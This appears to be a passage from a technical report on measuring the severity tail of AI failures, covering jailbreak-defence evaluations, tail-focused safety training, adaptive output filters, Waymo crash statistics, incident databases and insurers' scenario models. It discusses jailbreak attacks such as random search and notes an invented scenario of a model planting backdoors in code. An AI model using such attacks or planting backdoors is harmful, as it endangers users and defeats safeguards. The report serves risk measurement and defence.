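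RA-LLM and Goal Prioritization both lowered the average score, and the middle band shrank from 44.1% of responses to 7.1% and 13.3% respectively. But the share scoring 8 or higher rose slightly, so both curves cross the undefended one between 3 and 8, as the worked example warns can happen. In effect, the defences turned partial answers into refusals but did not prevent nearly complete ones. The cause of the small rise is unclear, and the rise may not be real, since the judge could be reacting to a difference in how defended models phrase their answers. Even so, an evaluator who looked only at the average would have wrongly concluded that both defences reduced the worst responses.

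Llama Guard removed 88% of failures in the top severity band and nearly all of those in the middle band, but it also blocked most harmless questions. Reš and colleagues caution that this may depend on how they set it up.

### What a capped score hides

The ES of these scores could fail to reflect the improvement from AlcaTRAz. Without a defence, 29.7% of responses score 10, so the ES, the average of the worst 10%, is exactly 10. If the share of 10s fell in line with the rest of the top band, about 16% of responses would still score 10 with the defence, and the ES would still be 10 even though the number of severe responses had fallen by almost half.

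The ES falls clearly only when the tail is very wide, such as the worst half of responses. The published shares and averages imply that the average score in that half fell from between 9.2 and 9.6 to between 7.0 and 7.8. When many responses reach the maximum score, the share at or above each level is more informative than the ES.

The ceiling also hides differences in harm. The score measures how fully a response complies with the request, so complete answers about a petty crime and a deadly one both get 10. To turn the scores into a loss curve, an evaluator would also have to grade each request by how harmful it is.

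The scores are rough. In a validation set of 1,104 responses, the judge differed from the consensus of five human raters by 1.4 points on average, and the raters often disagreed with each other. The same judge also guided the search that produced AlcaTRAz, so the defence may partly exploit the judge's quirks. Each model answered each prompt about once, too few times to reveal the very rare harmful answers that Angell and colleagues found by sampling the same request thousands of times.

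None of the attackers adapted to the defence. The median score fell only from 10 to 8 against random search, an attack that tries many variations of a prompt until one works. Capable attackers would probably choose methods like this, so the tail could be worse in real use than in the experiment.

Some automated judges also fail to grade the worst responses. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that its judge refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses. One especially effective attack produced 197 of the ungraded responses, of which 152 were successful breaches. Counting the refusals as safe would have understated that attack's success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence. Missing grades can hardly have affected the AlcaTRAz results, because at most 759 of about 850,000 responses in each setting have no score.

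### A defence that made failures milder

OpenAI has trained models with the explicit aim of making the remaining failures less severe. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how. Older models learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. If such a model misjudged the user, it might give full instructions. The newer training rewards each answer by

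reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both factors between 0 and 1. A severe violation has a safety score of 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A borderline one might have a safety score of 0.5, so with a helpfulness of 0.8 it earns 0.4. A safe answer that offers only general guidance, with a helpfulness of 0.6, earns 0.6. The model therefore does best by staying general when the details would be dangerous.

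The researchers compared two pairs of models. The models in one pair differed only in their safety training. The other pair was two released models, o3 with the older training and GPT-5 Thinking with the newer. A language model graded how harmful each unsafe answer was, as negligible, low, moderate or high. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

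These are shares of unsafe answers, and GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers to these prompts. The shares therefore didn't fall merely because mild failures became more common, and the rate of moderate and high harm per prompt must have fallen by more than the 66% that the shares alone imply.

Human reviewers found a similar pattern on 2,000 prompts about illegal or harmful activities. The table shows how much the newer training reduced unsafe answers.

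| | All answers rated unsafe or borderline unsafe | Answers rated clearly unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Models differing only in safety training | from 13% to 10%, a fall of about a quarter | fell by 33% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | from 15% to 10%, a fall of about a third | fell by 50% |

In both pairs the clearest failures fell by more than failures overall, the reverse of what happened with RA-LLM. The reviewers also more often judged the newer models' answers to be the more helpful, so ordinary performance did not obviously suffer.

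A failure rate can hide progress in making failures less severe. On openly malicious requests, the model with the newer training gave slightly more unsafe answers than an otherwise identical model, but Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably mild.

The pair of models that differs only in safety training gives the strongest evidence, because GPT-5 Thinking and o3 also differ in design and training data. The harm scale combines severity with likelihood, so a lower grade can mean a less likely harm rather than a milder one.

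### Screening by prompt

The Microsoft study *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) provides human severity labels that can be used to test a simple filter. It collected 1,250 prompts and the responses of GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with content filters switched off, and people labelled the severity of each prompt and each response separately. Of the responses, 11.3% were harmful to some degree, 3.7% were of medium or high severity, and 0.6% were of high severity. These percentages form an exceedance curve for this collection only, because annotators wrote the prompts to cover every severity level.

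Now suppose that a company reviews responses only when the prompt is itself harmful. The labels show which harmful responses it would review.

| Severity of response | Number | Reviewed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 66 | 29 |
| Medium | 39 | 36 | 3 |
| High | 7 | 7 | 0 |

This filter would miss 23% of the harmful responses, but mainly the mild ones, so its miss rate makes it look worse than it is. The first filter in the worked example is the opposite. The evidence about the most severe responses is thin because there were only seven. The filter would review all seven, but that is consistent with missing up to about a third of such responses in the long run. The calculation also assumes that the filter recognises harmful prompts as well as the human annotators did.

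Automated graders were much less reliable on responses than on prompts. When GPT-5 graded responses for four kinds of harm, it matched only 48% of the "harmful" labels that people had assigned, and only 23% of the "harmful" labels it assigned were correct. Its overall accuracy was 93% because most responses were safe. An exceedance curve drawn from such grades could be badly wrong in the tail even though the grader's overall accuracy was high.

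### Training on the worst share of responses

Developers can train a model specifically to reduce tail failures, rather than rely on a general defence to do so. The methods below all use another model's score for a response, such as its estimated toxicity, as a proxy for harm, so they can lower the ES of that score without lowering the ES of actual losses.

Language models usually learn from human preferences through reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to raise the average score of its responses, so good responses can make up for a few terrible ones. Risk-averse RLHF instead raises the average score of the worst fraction q of responses to each prompt, but a developer has to fix q before training. A later method, from *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), trains a single model that takes q as an input, so a user can choose how cautious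 it should be.

Their method rests on a formula that gives ES without sorting the responses:

ES_q = the maximum over η of [η − (1/q) × average shortfall below η].

The shortfall of a response is the amount by which its score is below η, or zero if the score is at least η. Take the earlier example in which 4% of runs score 0, 8% score 0.5 and 88% score 1, and let q be 10%. If η is 0.5, only the zeros fall short, the average shortfall is 0.02, and the formula gives 0.5 − 0.02/0.1 = 0.3. If η is 1, the average shortfall is 0.08 and the formula gives 0.2. The maximum is 0.3, which is the ES, and the η that achieves it is the VaR. During training, a small network learns to predict η while the language model learns to raise the whole expression.

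The main tests used Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The table shows results for two of the three tasks. The first two rows show models trained for a fixed q with the earlier method, and the last row shows the adjustable model, set to the fraction being measured.

| Model | Positive tone of film reviews, worst 20% | Worst 80% | Toxicity of text, worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
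| Trained on the worst 10% | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.105 | 0.086 |
| Trained on the worst 90% | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.292 | 0.094 |
| Adjustable | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.083 |

For film reviews, where a higher score is better, the cautious model, trained on the worst 10%, did much better in the tail but worse over most responses. For toxicity, where a lower score is better, the cautious model did better on both measures, as it did on the third task, avoiding harmful answers. But a toxicity score doesn't measure whether the text is useful, so this is weak evidence that caution has no drawbacks.

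The film review figures also vary widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.25. They cannot all describe the same set of responses. If the worst 20% averaged 0.29 and the worst 80% averaged 0.89, the responses in between would have to average 1.09, but scores cannot exceed 1.

The adjustable model nevertheless came close to separately trained models at nearly every level, and it took only 8% longer to train than one fixed model. The results were similar when a different language model judged the responses, so the gains do not depend entirely on the scores used in training.

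The larger problem is that the worst 10% of responses is not a very extreme tail. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses makes up only a thousandth of it, so it would have little effect on the ES unless its score were enormously worse than the others, and training would rarely sample it.

### Searching for bad responses to train on

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) addresses this sampling problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model directly learns to avoid a bad response only when it produces that response during training. As training makes bad responses rarer, the model has fewer chances to learn to avoid them.

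Their method, RePULSe, trains a second model to find bad responses that the main model might still give. It plays the same part as the proposal distribution in importance sampling. If p(x) is the main model's probability of giving response x and r(x) is the response's score, the second model aims to produce x with a probability proportional to

p(x) × e^(−βr(x)).

The constant β sets how strongly the second model is skewed towards low-scoring responses. With β = 1, if two responses are equally likely under the main model but one scores two points lower, the second model should produce the lower-scoring one about 7.4 times as often. The main model then trains both to raise the average score of its own responses and to lower the probability of the bad responses the second model found.

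In a toy experiment, a small model completed the phrase "This man is a" with two tokens, few enough that the total probability of all completions containing a listed swear word could be calculated exactly. Ordinary training reduced this probability quickly and then stalled. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with nearly the same average score.

Larger tests used models with 135 million and one billion parameters and a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. The researchers counted a response as bad if its score was near the bottom of the range, which for the smaller model meant below −5 on a scale from about −7 to 7. RePULSe generally had a lower rate of bad responses for a given average performance. It also seemed to resist an automated jailbreak better, though that test had only ten prompts.

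Zhao and colleagues found similar improvements in ES, which they measured for the smaller model over the worst 0.01% of responses. This is much further into the tail than the worst 10%, but each training run had only 50,000 test responses, so its ES was the average of five responses. Using ten runs makes the comparison more reliable, but it is still based on only about 50 responses for each method.

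RePULSe uses about twice as much computation per update, so in the main comparison it made half as many updates as the other methods. It still performed better. But when training was far from complete, the other methods gained more from their additional updates and outperformed it.

Some loss of average performance is also unavoidable. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, to keep its writing fluent. Under that penalty, even a model with the best possible average still gives bad responses occasionally. Any model that gives fewer bad responses than every model with that average must have a lower average. RePULSe can improve the trade-off between average performance and avoiding bad responses, but cannot remove it.

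A low score does not always indicate harm. For harmless prompts, the second model often produced nonsense, such as a muddled list of metals when asked about the benefits of drinking water. Training against nonsensical responses may improve the model, but it uses effort that could have gone towards training against dangerous ones. The second model is also a hazard because it learns to be harmful, and a capable version could do damage if someone stole or released it.

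### Adjusting a filter to meet an ES target

A developer can also control what reaches the user without changing the model. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that filters out responses whose estimated toxicity is above a threshold, and adjusts the threshold after every round. The method aims to keep the ES of the toxicity that users see at or below a target. It uses the same formula as risk-conditioned training, reversed to apply to losses.

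Let R be the toxicity in the latest round and c the current estimate of the VaR. For the worst 15% of rounds, the method calculates

ℓ = c + (R − c)/0.15 if R is above c, and ℓ = c otherwise.

The threshold falls when ℓ is above the target, which makes the filter stricter, and rises when ℓ is below the target, which relaxes it. The threshold changes by 0.05 × (ℓ − target) each time, and the method then updates c.

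Suppose the target is 0.1 and c is 0.05. After a harmless round, ℓ is 0.05 and the threshold rises by 0.0025. After a round with a toxicity of 0.35, ℓ is 2.05 and the threshold falls by 0.0975. One such round therefore lowers the threshold by as much as 39 harmless rounds raise it.

Chen and colleagues prove that the ES over T rounds exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by √T. Unlike forecasts that assume the future resembles the test set, this bound holds even if an adversary chooses the prompts and keeps changing them. However, the method must be given the true toxicity after each round, and toxicity must have a known maximum.

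The experiments applied the method to responses from Llama 3.2-3B, first with a stable mixture and then with responses that became more toxic over time, either gradually or in sudden jumps. In all three cases the ES settled near the target of 0.1. A fixed threshold, chosen from the first 1,000 samples, kept the ES far below the target by filtering much more than necessary.

The "true" toxicity came from an existing automated classifier, and the filter used a deliberately biased version of the same classifier. The test shows that the controller can correct for a flawed filter, but not that it controls harm as people would judge it. Filtering can also leave the user with no answer if every candidate response is above the threshold, and the method counts this as zero loss. The published results report the ES and the threshold but not how often this happened.

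A system can meet the target exactly and still produce some of the worst responses. If 1.5% of rounds had the maximum toxicity of 1 and all others had none, the average over the worst 15% would be exactly 0.1. A service with a million responses a day would then produce 15,000 maximally toxic ones daily. A developer could set the target for the worst 0.1% of rounds instead, but the proven limit on the overshoot would then be well over 10,000 times looser for the same number of rounds.

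## Records of deployed systems: driverless-car crashes and AI incident databases

Driverless-car records document actual harm, whereas experiments on language models score text. US operators must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), including how badly anyone was hurt. Waymo, the dominant operator, also publishes how many miles its cars drive with no human at the wheel. An analyst can combine injury severity with miles driven, the measure of exposure, to draw an exceedance curve from real events.

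### Crash rates at each level of severity

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) summarises two early comparisons with human drivers. In 2024, Waymo researchers compared 7.1 million driverless miles with police crash records, adjusting for vehicle type, road type and unreported crashes. Waymo's cars had 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers.

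The same year, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars with those for human drivers, matched by zip code. Waymo's property-damage claims were 88% less frequent and its injury claims 92% less frequent. Against newer cars with driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

In both studies the reduction is larger for the worse outcome, but the claims study is weak evidence of a pattern. Waymo had nine property-damage claims and two injury claims, compared with about 75 and 25 expected for human drivers. With so few claims, the 95% intervals for the two reductions overlap, running from 77% to 95% for property damage and from 71% to 99% for injuries.

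A later Waymo study covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into 11 types. Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, the reduction for suspected serious injuries was 85%.

Waymo has since updated its figures. The table combines its update at 170 million miles, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), with its newest figures, which run to June 2026.

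| Driverless miles | Fewer crashes with any injury | Fewer crashes with an airbag deployed | Fewer crashes with a serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 82% | 83% | 92% |
| 220 million | 82% | 82% | 94% |
| 271.3 million | 82% | 82% | 95% |

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same cities. Waymo counted only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, leaving out freeways, and gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raised the human rate for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo did not make this adjustment for the other two columns.

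The published rates imply that Waymo's cars had three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The 95% interval for the reduction is therefore about 85% to 99%. Three crashes would also fit the two earlier updates, so the estimated reduction may have risen from 92% to 95% because Waymo drove another 100 million miles without a fourth such crash. Human drivers would have had about 20 in that distance.

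This is much better evidence that the worst crashes fell furthest. If serious crashes had fallen by only 82%, like injury crashes in general, about ten would be expected, and the chance of three or fewer would be below 1%. A plausible reason for the larger drop is that intersection crashes fell more than front-to-rear crashes. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. Intersections account for 27% of fatal crashes, according to eWeek.

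Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, finds that in rear-end crashes above a minimum severity, a driverless car strikes another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle strikes it. Human drivers strike other vehicles as often as they are struck. However, the number of head-on crashes that deployed an airbag was not clearly lower than expected (nine against 13).

Reporting may account for some of the pattern. Waymo has to report any contact that allegedly causes damage or injury, but people often don't report minor crashes, so the comparison can make human drivers look safer than they are, especially for minor crashes. Jang reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in 2026 and found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. This supports the direction of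 Waymo's results, though it covers less severe crashes than the 95% figure.

Empty cars also make driverless crashes milder. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. In a comparison of 167 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, someone was hurt in 14% of those with an empty car and 44% of those with an occupied one, compared with 66% of crashes with human drivers. Jang calculates that empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. The lower harm is real, but empty cars add miles without adding passenger trips, so a rate per passenger trip would look less favourable than a rate per mile.

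### Where the exceedance curve runs out

The grades form a coarse exceedance curve, with exposure measured in miles. The first row uses Jang's count of all crashes reported to NHTSA in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026, and the next three use Waymo's figures to June 2026.

| Crash at least this severe | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Average miles between Waymo crashes |
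|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported crash | 5.6 | no comparable figure | 180,000 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1.5 million |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 3.4 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.011 | 0.21 | 90 million |

The last column is equivalent to a return period, but in miles instead of years. The airbag row doesn't strictly belong on the same scale, because an airbag can deploy without injuring anyone. Tows would be an even worse measure of severity. In 791 crashes only the driverless car needed a tow, while the other vehicle needed one in 159. Jang explains that operators collect any driverless car that can't resume driving by itself, however light the damage.

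A continuous measure of crash severity would give a finer curve. Waymo uses its sensors to estimate how much each vehicle's speed changed in a collision, which is one of the best predictors of injury when vehicles collide. Waymo reports that the change was below 1 mph in 41% of crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. The rest of the distribution would help estimate the tail, but Waymo's page gives no other threshold. Waymo also says there is no reliable figure for human drivers to compare with the 41%.

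The curve has almost no data on outcomes worse than serious injury. If a driverless fleet had driven 200 million miles without a death, the 3/n rule would put the 95% upper bound on its death rate at 1.5 per 100 million miles. The US rate was 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. For 2026, NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 for the first quarter, and the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* estimates 1.12 for the first half. Driving 200 million miles without a death would therefore be consistent with a death rate above that of human drivers.

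Waymo's main figures count deaths and serious injuries together. They imply only three crashes in this combined grade, so at most three were fatal. The true number could be higher, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the police report in time. The table shows the upper bound for each possibility.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles |
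|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

Even with no fatal crashes, the bound would only match the national rate, which is an imperfect comparison because it covers freeways and rural roads and counts people killed instead of crashes. It would take about 545 million miles without a death to show that the death rate is half the human one, and about 5.5 billion to show a 95% reduction, like the one for serious injuries. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in its earlier update, reaching 5.5 billion would take roughly 25 more years, though a growing fleet would get there sooner.

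One could instead extrapolate from the serious injuries. Combining the national death rate with Waymo's benchmark gives roughly one death for every 19 or 20 serious crashes among human drivers. At the same ratio, Waymo would have about 0.06 deaths per 100 million miles. This is a reasonable guess, and it suggests that Waymo's cars are much less deadly than human drivers. But it assumes that a serious driverless crash is as likely to kill as a serious human one, and three crashes are too few to test that. It also doesn't account for a rare software fault that causes crashes across the whole fleet at once.

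### New cities and new software

All these figures pool several cities and software versions. Pooling is unavoidable at the top of the curve, because three crashes are too few to divide much further. The published city figures imply that two happened in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, but the evidence is weaker for Atlanta than for Los Angeles. Waymo's cars have driven 67 million miles in Los Angeles, and human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes over that distance. The cars have driven only 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about two. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having no serious crashes there.

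Jang's pricing study asks how much an insurer should trust each city's own record. It covers 648 crashes of any severity over an estimated 116 million miles. The rates range from 2.90 per million miles in Phoenix to 10.15 in Austin, with an overall rate of 5.59. Actuaries combine the two using a credibility weight Z:

estimate = Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the overall rate, with Z = miles/(miles + K).

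The constant K is large when a city's rate fluctuates a lot over time and small when the cities' underlying rates differ widely. Here K is about 56 million miles, the distance at which a city's own record gets half the weight. Phoenix, with 47 million miles, gets a weight of 0.46, and Austin, with 7 million, gets 0.12. Austin's estimate is therefore 0.12 × 10.15 + 0.88 × 5.59, or about 6.1 crashes per million miles, which is much closer to the overall rate (5.59) than to Austin's own (10.15).

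Those weights are low for cities with between 74 and 254 crashes each, because counts of that size would give fairly precise rates if chance were the only source of variation. Jang instead measured how much the rate varied between software versions and quarters within each city, and that variation makes past rates less reliable for predicting future ones.

For cities where Waymo had no usable record, Jang predicts the rate from cities with similar streets, population and crash history.

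| City | Predicted crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Denver | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 |
| Boston | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 |
| Miami | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.3 |

The top of Miami's interval is about 250 times the bottom. A first million miles of driving there would help only somewhat. Miami's central estimate would move to 0.30 if those miles included no crashes, or to 2.13 if they included three.

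The central estimates also look too low, since all three are far below the lowest rate in any city studied. This is probably because Jang's formula for a new city leaves out the effect of the software version. For the version involved in about 99% of the crashes, the model multiplies the rate by about six. Including this factor would raise the three predictions to between 4 and 7 crashes per million miles, close to the overall rate.

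The software effect is hard to interpret because public records do not show how many miles each version has driven. A version with few crashes may be safe or just rarely used. Jang notes that each release can change the risk abruptly, whereas the population of human drivers changes slowly. An insurer that had every mile and crash for each release could estimate the change in minor crashes fairly quickly. But serious crashes occur once per 90 million miles, so a release might be out of use before it had one.

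Jang's model also predicts only how often crashes happen, not how much they cost. Most of the crashes did not lead to an insurance claim. The claims study found about 0.43 claims per million miles, less than a tenth of the rate of reported crashes.

### Incident databases

For most other AI systems, nobody publishes a measure of use comparable to miles driven. The main public records are incident databases, which volunteers and researchers compile largely from news reports. The best known is the AI Incident Database. The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds severity ratings to that database's entries.

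Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed 1,498 incidents from the tracker. Each incident is rated for ten kinds of harm, including physical, financial and environmental harm and harm to privacy and democracy. Each kind has separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description, which makes 30 ratings per incident. The scale runs from 0 to 5 and only ranks severity.

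Most ratings are low. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) are rated level 1 and ten (0.7%) are rated level 5. Like the user reports of misbehaving agents, these ratings don't show how often such losses occur.

Giudici and colleagues summarise the ratings with two sets of scores, which rank the categories in nearly opposite orders. The first measures how far the ratings lean towards the severe end. For direct harm, malicious content ranks highest and environmental harm lowest. The second measures how concentrated incidents are across the five severity levels, and here environmental harm ranks first and malicious content last. They suggest that the categories with the highest concentration may deserve closer attention.

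That suggestion seems mistaken. The concentration score is high whenever nearly all incidents have the same rating, even a mild one. One version of the score would be 0.462 if every incident had the same rating, and environmental harm scores 0.461. Environmental harm ranks first because almost every incident did little of it. Giudici and colleagues do caution that a high score does not by itself mean greater severity.

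The ratings can also be wrong about the worst events. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles from 2014 to early 2025 and gave a weight to each grade of an existing severity rating.

| Grade | Weight | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 33 |
| Minor | 3 | 39 |
| Substantial | 10 | 3 |
| Severe | 50 | 0 |

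Negligible and minor incidents made up 96% of the total. The monthly number of incidents showed no clear trend (p = 0.775). The severity-weighted total rose slightly, but the rise was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.078). Abraham and colleagues suggest that incidents may be shifting towards higher impact even though their number is stable.

The three incidents rated "substantial" were navigation directions during a wildfire, allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian. The fatal crashes involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018 are not among them, so both must have been rated minor or negligible. The rating was designed to measure effects on national security. Regrading the two deaths as severe would raise the total weighted severity by about half. Both happened in the first half of the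 period, so regrading them would also weaken or reverse the upward trend. The weights are also arbitrary, because the grades only rank incidents by severity.

Better descriptions would not entirely solve this. Jang compared operators' written accounts of crashes with the separate injury and airbag fields in their reports to NHTSA. At least 7.5% of the accounts of injury crashes left out the injury, and at least 18% of those for crashes with an airbag deployment left out the deployment. A person or language model grading severity from the text alone would miss those injuries and deployments.

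### Which incidents get reported

Reporting bias can change the shape of an exceedance curve as well as its height. Suppose the press covers the service in the worked example and reports 1 in 1,000 mild failures, 1 in 10 moderate failures and every severe failure.

| Failure type | Share of failures | Chance of a report | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 99% | 0.1% | 47.6% |
| Moderate | 1% | 10% | 47.6% |
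| Severe | 0.01% | 100% | 4.8% |

A curve drawn from the reports would overstate the share of severe failures almost 500-fold. If journalists then covered half as many mild failures, the severe share of reports would rise to 6.3%, even though the failures themselves had not changed. An analyst who knew the chance that a failure of each severity gets reported could reweight the incidents, much as in importance sampling, but nobody knows these chances for AI incidents. Reports can also understate the share of severe failures if companies settle their worst cases privately.

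California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report every collision, which allows a rare test of how well news-based records track actual events. Abraham and colleagues compared the California reports with the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The database had at most four incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12. Allowing for a two-month delay in news coverage raised it to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant.

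The two records sometimes moved in opposite directions. When Cruise suspended its robotaxis in October 2023, its collisions fell almost to zero, but incidents in the database rose because the story attracted so much coverage.

Adjusting for exposure can also change the trend. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat, while the number per million autonomous miles fell. That decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), and the comparison is rough because it divides incidents from several places by miles driven in California. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the popularity of eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.

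### A tail exponent for news coverage

In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a much larger database by searching hundreds of millions of news articles with keywords and a language model. They found 264,776 reports of specific incidents and grouped those that seemed to describe the same event, which gave 54,386 incidents. About 30% of the incidents have a single report. The average is 4.87 reports per incident, and the maximum is 151.

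They also fitted a power law to the tail of the number of news reports per incident and found an exponent of 2.53. This is not an estimate of the tail exponent of AI losses, because the calculation doesn't use the amount of harm. An embarrassing chatbot reply can attract a hundred articles, and a company's loss of millions may go unreported.

The exponent needs careful interpretation even as a measure of coverage, because such fits usually describe the probability of each exact size. If this one does, the exponent for exceeding a given size is one lower, or about 1.53. By the formula for a pure Pareto tail, the ES would then be 2.9 times the VaR instead of 1.7 times. The difference hardly matters for news reports, but an insurer who used the wrong exponent for losses would badly underestimate the tail.

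The grouping method probably affects the tail as well. For each report, it runs two searches for possible matches and keeps the 150 closest from each. It then groups reports only if every one matches every other. The largest group has 151 reports, one more than the search limit, so the limit may have set the maximum. The strict matching rule also tends to split incidents. In a test with 351 known incidents, it produced 476 groups. A looser rule that Zhang and colleagues tried first put more than 260,000 reports into a single group.

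RiskNet has risk labels, but they are a poor substitute for data on losses. The four risk levels are legal categories from the EU's AI Act. The language model that assigned them to the whole collection was right only 54% of the time in testing. The sources are also uneven, since about two-thirds of the incident reports come from one commercial collection of negative news from China.

### Dividing incidents by usage

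An appendix to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* tries to construct a measure like deaths per vehicle mile for the most advanced AI systems. It combines several data series into an index of incidents and an index of usage, both set to 1 in 2023.

The incident index averages four series: generative-AI entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic each publish, such as content removals, banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The usage index covers the numbers of ChatGPT and Gemini users, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text that models process, and companies' spending on access to models, with spending given double weight.

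By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.8 and the usage index to 19.3, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%. To test this, the appendix recalculates the ratio after leaving out each series and each pair of series. The ratio falls in 44 of 45 versions. The exception leaves out both the public incidents and the lawsuits, so its incident index contains only company figures, which include little data for 2023.

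This shows that the result does not depend on a single source, but the sources may still measure the wrong thing. A banned account may represent a harm that the company prevented, and a company that invests more in detection will find more violations. Usage figures are also distorted, because reasoning models process far more text for each answer and Google's total includes the AI in ordinary searches. The only comparison within one company, between OpenAI's moderation figures and ChatGPT messages, shows a fall of just 12.5%, though it covers only 2024 to 2025.

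The treatment of missing data also affects the incident index. Leaving out the AI Incident Database raises the index from 3.8 to 5.9, which is more than dropping one number from a plain average of four positive numbers could raise it. The gaps in the 2023 figures must therefore affect the result in some other way.

Underreporting could account for the whole decline. Usage grew about five times as much as incidents, so if the share of incidents that became public had fallen to a fifth of its 2023 level, the true rate would not have changed. According to the report, growing underreporting probably outweighs the effect of greater press attention. A fivefold drop in the share made public seems large for two years, but companies have good reasons to keep failures private, and no public data rule it out.

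Even if the decline is real, it is only a decline in the frequency of incidents. The number of incidents in the index still nearly quadrupled, so total losses would have risen unless the average loss fell by almost three-quarters. If the average loss had grown fivefold, the expected loss per unit of usage would be the same as in 2023.

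## Insurers' scenario models for losses that have not yet happened

Incident records contain only losses that have already occurred. Insurers' catastrophe models for hurricanes and earthquakes therefore include hypothetical events, and some in the industry want similar models for AI. Their main concern is accumulation risk, the risk that one cause, such as a fault in a widely used AI model, produces many losses at once.

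### How invented events become a curve

A hurricane model's event set contains thousands of storms, which modellers create by varying the paths and strengths of real ones. They check the storms' yearly rates against historical landfalls. An exposure map shows which insured buildings lie in each storm's path, and a damage function converts the wind speed at each building into a loss. Finally, a computer simulates many years of storms.

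An insurer applying this approach to AI might have 1,000 client firms, 400 of which use the same AI model. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Event | Yearly rate | Firms that lose money | Loss per firm | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day-long outage | 0.5 | 200 | $20,000 | $4 million |
| Faulty update that gives wrong answers for a week | 0.05 | 100 | $200,000 | $20 million |
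| Hidden backdoor in code the model writes | 0.005 | 200 | $2 million | $400 million |

The computer simulates 100,000 years. For each year, it draws the number of events at random from the rates and records the largest loss. About 500 years contain a backdoor, and about 5,350 have a loss of at least $20 million. Sorting the years by their largest loss gives the exceedance curve. The 1-in-100-year loss is the 1,000th largest, which is $20 million, and the 1-in-250-year loss is the 400th largest, which is $400 million.

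If the backdoor's rate were 0.003 instead of 0.005, only about 300 simulated years would contain one, and the 1-in-250-year loss would fall from $400 million to $20 million. Simulating more years wouldn't help to choose between the two rates, because they are inputs to the simulation.

### What data exist for a fault in an AI model

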